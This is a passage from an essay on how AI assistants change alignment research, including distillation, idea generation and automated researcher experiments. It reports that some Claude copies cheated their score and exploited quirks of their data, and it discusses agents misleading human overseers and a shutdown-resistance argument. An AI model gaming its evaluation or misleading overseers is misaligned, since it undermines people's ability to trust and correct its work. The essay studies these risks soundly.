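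A sensible division of labour between experts and models might depend on what a sentence claims. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes everything on his blog that expresses an opinion or uses "I", but lets models update the documentation for his code. He still deletes sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain" from that documentation, because the model has made up a reason that he never had. The equivalent in a distillation would be a sentence about why a researcher adopted an assumption or what a theorem is for. Wentworth most wanted such sentences from distillers, and a model can write plausible ones without any basis in the source. An expert short of time could check a model's restatement of the definitions word by word, but write the motivation personally or ask the original researcher for it.

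Lin and colleagues propose something similar for surveys. A community would maintain one "live" survey instead of many separate articles, with automated updates, human curators and a record of every change. This would concentrate the checking where most people read, and readers could see who had approved what. It would also need curators willing to spend years on work that has so far brought distillers little recognition.

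LessWrong's blocks name the model that wrote a passage but don't record whether anyone has compared the passage with its source. A short signed note could record this, for example "I checked the definitions and the main argument against the original, but not the proof." Readers would know what had been checked and whom to ask, and a writer could honestly sign a machine draft without claiming to have written it.

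## Has effort moved from explaining old ideas to producing new ones?

In 2022, alignment researchers disagreed about whether they lacked ideas or had failed to digest the ones they had. If assistants explain existing research very cheaply, the people who used to explain it can do other work. The hopeful prediction is that they will work on new ideas, and that a lack of ideas will be the only one of these two problems left.

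Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their time reading, 10% coming up with ideas and 50% on execution, which includes coding, experiments and writing up. An assistant makes reading four times faster and execution twice as fast but doesn't help with ideas. As a percentage of its former length, the same project now takes

40/4 + 10 + 50/2 = 45

Coming up with ideas takes as many hours as before, but its share of the project has risen from 10% to 22%. Even if reading and execution took no time at all, the project would still take 10% of the time it used to, so the researcher can't become more than ten times as fast without also coming up with ideas faster.

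However, the researcher's colleagues have assistants too. If their publications double the amount the researcher needs to read, reading takes 20 units of time instead of 10, the project takes 55% as long as it did before, and the share of time spent on ideas falls to 18%. So the prediction depends on how much the tools add to the reading, and on whether models really are no help with ideas.

### Signs of a shift since 2023

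A direct test would be to ask alignment researchers how they divided their hours in 2022 and how they divide them now. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, doesn't provide that data. It sorts about 800 links by research agenda, without separating work that proposes ideas from work that explains them. Arb spent about two hours on each entry and admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it probably misses many ideas that are new and half formed. It also leaves out whole areas, such as policy and misuse.

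Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that people there wrote most of the research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude wrote almost all of it by the time of his post. He also cites an informal poll from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

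The poll suggests that the tools save a lot of work, but it doesn't show what people did with the time they saved. Neither the yearly review nor the account by Leike, whose employer sells such tools, measures whether anyone has moved from explaining ideas to producing them. The clearest change they describe is in execution, which involves neither explaining ideas nor producing new ones.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

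The evidence on whether models can produce ideas themselves is much better. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' and slightly less feasible.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to test. Of these ideas, 19 came from experts and 24 from a model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

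| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Once people tried the ideas, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly further than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended up ahead, but with each idea counted once, that lead could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas before anyone tried them, but not that the experts had better ideas.

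The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. But untested ideas will probably remain hard to judge. In most cases, an idea's score before the experiments only weakly predicted its score afterwards. Conceptual alignment research often has no experiment to run, so an idea that merely sounds good could keep its high score for years.

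Running the experiments automatically doesn't fully solve the problem either. Si, Yang and colleagues built software that carries out a model's ideas for training language models and reports how well they worked, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). When models used these results to search for better ideas, they often stopped improving early. When the team trained a model on the results, its average idea got better but its best ideas did not, because it had converged on simple ones.

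### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Models have done much better on alignment problems with a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

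PGR = (strong model's score after the teaching − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong model could score 80 at best. If the strong model reaches 75 after the teaching, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 combined hours, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours Claude somewhat, since two people working eight hours a day would put in only about 112 hours in seven days.

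The copies' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which they had not worked on. But it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in Claude Sonnet 4's production training. This was an early trial of a single idea, though the copies also tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

People still contributed some of the variety by giving each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore its teacher.

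Anthropic acknowledges that current models may lack research taste, but suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for this. The bottleneck in alignment research would then move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

A larger experiment followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. These included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. (Kirchner had helped to assemble the Alignment Research Dataset in 2022.)

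For each behaviour, four "librarian" agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about half an hour and got a score from a separate program. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

A method's score was the geometric mean, over several tests, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieved 40% on one test and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that made no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on a single test. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen.

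For comparison, 28 people submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours each, at $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. For each of the seven behaviours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass.

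Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per behaviour, while the human result was the best of about four, so the agents had many more chances to be lucky. If all the methods were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would be about 8 points too high on average, and the best of four about 3.

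The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents can supply promising ideas cheaply than that their ideas are better than those of experts. It also covers only problems that people had already defined and built tests for. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

### Old ideas behind the new ones

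Many of the agents' ideas stayed close to the literature. Of the methods they proposed for reducing a model's tendency to give in to users' false beliefs, 98% used the same basic training technique, from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues made agents work only on proposals that another model rated as novel, that model rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at stopping the tested model from agreeing with users.

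In another test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. But every run began with a survey of earlier research, so the agents may still have depended on human ideas even when they chose their own direction.

That survey was a form of distillation. For each method, a librarian agent wrote down the key insight, when it would and wouldn't help, and how to reproduce it. The best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% in a run without the survey, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain the drop. Still, agents that could search the web themselves apparently did better when another model had first distilled the literature for them.

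The agents also gave people more to read. They proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could inspect by rerunning them, so each needed a short paper that a person could follow. One monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out an important detail. This check is useful but requires code. The agents had to write the papers before they saw any results, so each paper gives the reason for trying its method but can't explain why it worked.

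### Two rejected papers

A score also doesn't show how well a model handles some of the hardest parts of research, such as deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these parts by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished conference papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as if for a leading conference.

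The two reviewers rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but thought its initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The agent did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments.

The agent tested its most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and soon gave them up when the first results were disappointing. For the paper on personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other models reviewed its drafts and raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims rather than designing a better experiment. Both papers reported a negative result on weak evidence, with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

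The explanations were poor too, even after the research team had asked the agent to rewrite both papers because the first versions were inscrutable. One reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The other called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". The paper on personas had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way. But the study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic limits its use for frontier AI research.

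Even so, the results suggest that producing ideas takes several skills, which may not be equally scarce. The agent could suggest hypotheses that experts respected. It couldn't tell which were worth more work or find a better approach when one failed, though a person who had read the same results might have done both.

### Where researchers think the shortage is

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had made a similar distinction a few months earlier. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides research into four kinds of work.

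| Kind of work | Example | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a known set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for a new capability | Steady progress, with no wall in sight |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast, with no leap within 18 months |
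| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks most of the research agendas his team follows are stuck on formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. For three of the five agendas, the researchers explicitly say they haven't found the right questions. A model can suggest 20 definitions, but somebody has to recognise which one captures the worry. Africa therefore advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments and to back researchers with good judgement. His advice doesn't show what funders have actually done, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin. He was also one of the two reviewers who rejected the agent's papers, so those rejections aren't independent support for his view.

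Under this division, some explanation is still hard to automate. One of Africa's examples of strategic judgement is drawing together a body of research to update the field's view of how AI could cause harm. This is a form of digestion, and he expects it to be among the last things that models take over. Formalisation is also close to what Olah and Carter admired in the best explanations, which transform an idea as they explain it.

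Leike is more optimistic about getting around the shortage. In *Alignment is not solved*, he concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on training models for hard tasks that nobody can score reliably. But he thinks researchers can turn much of alignment into measurable problems, let models try many things and filter the results. He adds that decisions based on taste currently take up a very small fraction of research time, so automating the rest would still help greatly.

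The arithmetic supports both Leike and Africa. If taste takes up 2% of a researcher's time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the same work takes 2 + 98/10 = 11.8% of its former time. The researcher then gets more than eight times as much done, as Leike hopes. But taste now takes up 17% of the researcher's time, so further automation of the other tasks helps less, as Africa expects.

Neither calculation includes the risk that the research is wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if AI agents do much of the alignment research and people use it to decide whether the next model is safe. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could mislead those people. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents can also make mistakes unlike any a person would make, and produce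 so much work that reviewers rush.

Combining results creates another problem. Imagine ten papers that each double the odds that a model is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend entirely on one shared assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1 and the chance that the model is unsafe at 33%. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues make the same point with ten papers that share a theory of how models behave. Each paper could be correct within its scope, and each summary faithful, while the overall conclusion was badly wrong.

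Someone therefore has to find the assumptions that a group of papers share and state them clearly, which is an unusually demanding kind of distillation. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent do something similar, which they call compactification. The agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new papers that captured what it had learned, leaving people much less to check. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the first agent would be scored on how well the second did.

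Nobody appears to have tested this yet, and the scoring could reward a paper that leaves out an argument's assumptions. The argument in the invented post about shutdown assumes a perfect model of the environment. A paper that said only "an agent will resist being switched off" would omit that assumption but still let the second agent predict the post's conclusion. The method would need to reward agents for keeping assumptions as well as conclusions. A paper that works well for another language model might also be hard for a person to read.

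### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Contrary to the prediction at the start of this section, machine-made results might increase the need for digestion. The mathematician Terence Tao came close to predicting this in March 2026. In a conversation reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he said that people can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem and that the bottleneck is verifying and evaluating them. He also pointed out that people who work on a proof develop expertise, find new questions and record instructive dead ends. A machine can reach the result without leaving any of that for other people.

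Mathematicians soon had far more AI-generated mathematics to read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families.

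If a specialist needed a week to understand one family, one person would need more than seven years to understand all 372. Few people would want to do that, but when several specialists care about the same family, Olah and Carter's argument for distillation applies, except that the poorly explained work comes from a machine instead of a human researcher.

A computer can check some of the proofs, which makes the volume easier to manage. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a machine-checkable version in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI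 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group had not endorsed them.

Checking a proof isn't the same as explaining it, as an earlier OpenAI result showed. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a computer-checked Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, readers of the paper were not studying the argument that the computer had checked.

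At a meeting in London that October, mathematicians criticised how AI companies were handling their results. Hindustan Times describes many of the recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". Earlier that month, Tao had said at Caltech that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes him as saying that more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" would now actively harm the field.

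OpenAI expects people to do some of the work of making sense of its models' proofs. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied an earlier set of machine-made proofs in August, expressed hope that mathematicians would place the results in context. With the October release, OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. But it also plans to improve the explanations in future papers, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If its models learn to explain their own proofs well, the need for explanation could grow without creating much work for human distillers.

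Alignment research hasn't had a release on this scale. The closest equivalent is the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents produced. Those methods have scores, so people can see which ones worked even if nobody has explained why. A conceptual argument has neither a score nor a Lean proof, so researchers would have to understand a machine's argument before they could safely rely on it. A few hundred plausible arguments of that kind could take up more of the field's time than 722 mathematics manuscripts.

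Machine-made work could also undo the time saved on reading in the example of the researcher. If it quadruples what the researcher needs to read, reading four times faster only keeps up, and reading takes 40 units again. The project then takes 40 + 10 + 25 = 75 units, or 75% of its former length. All of the time saved comes from faster execution, and the share spent on ideas falls back to 13%.
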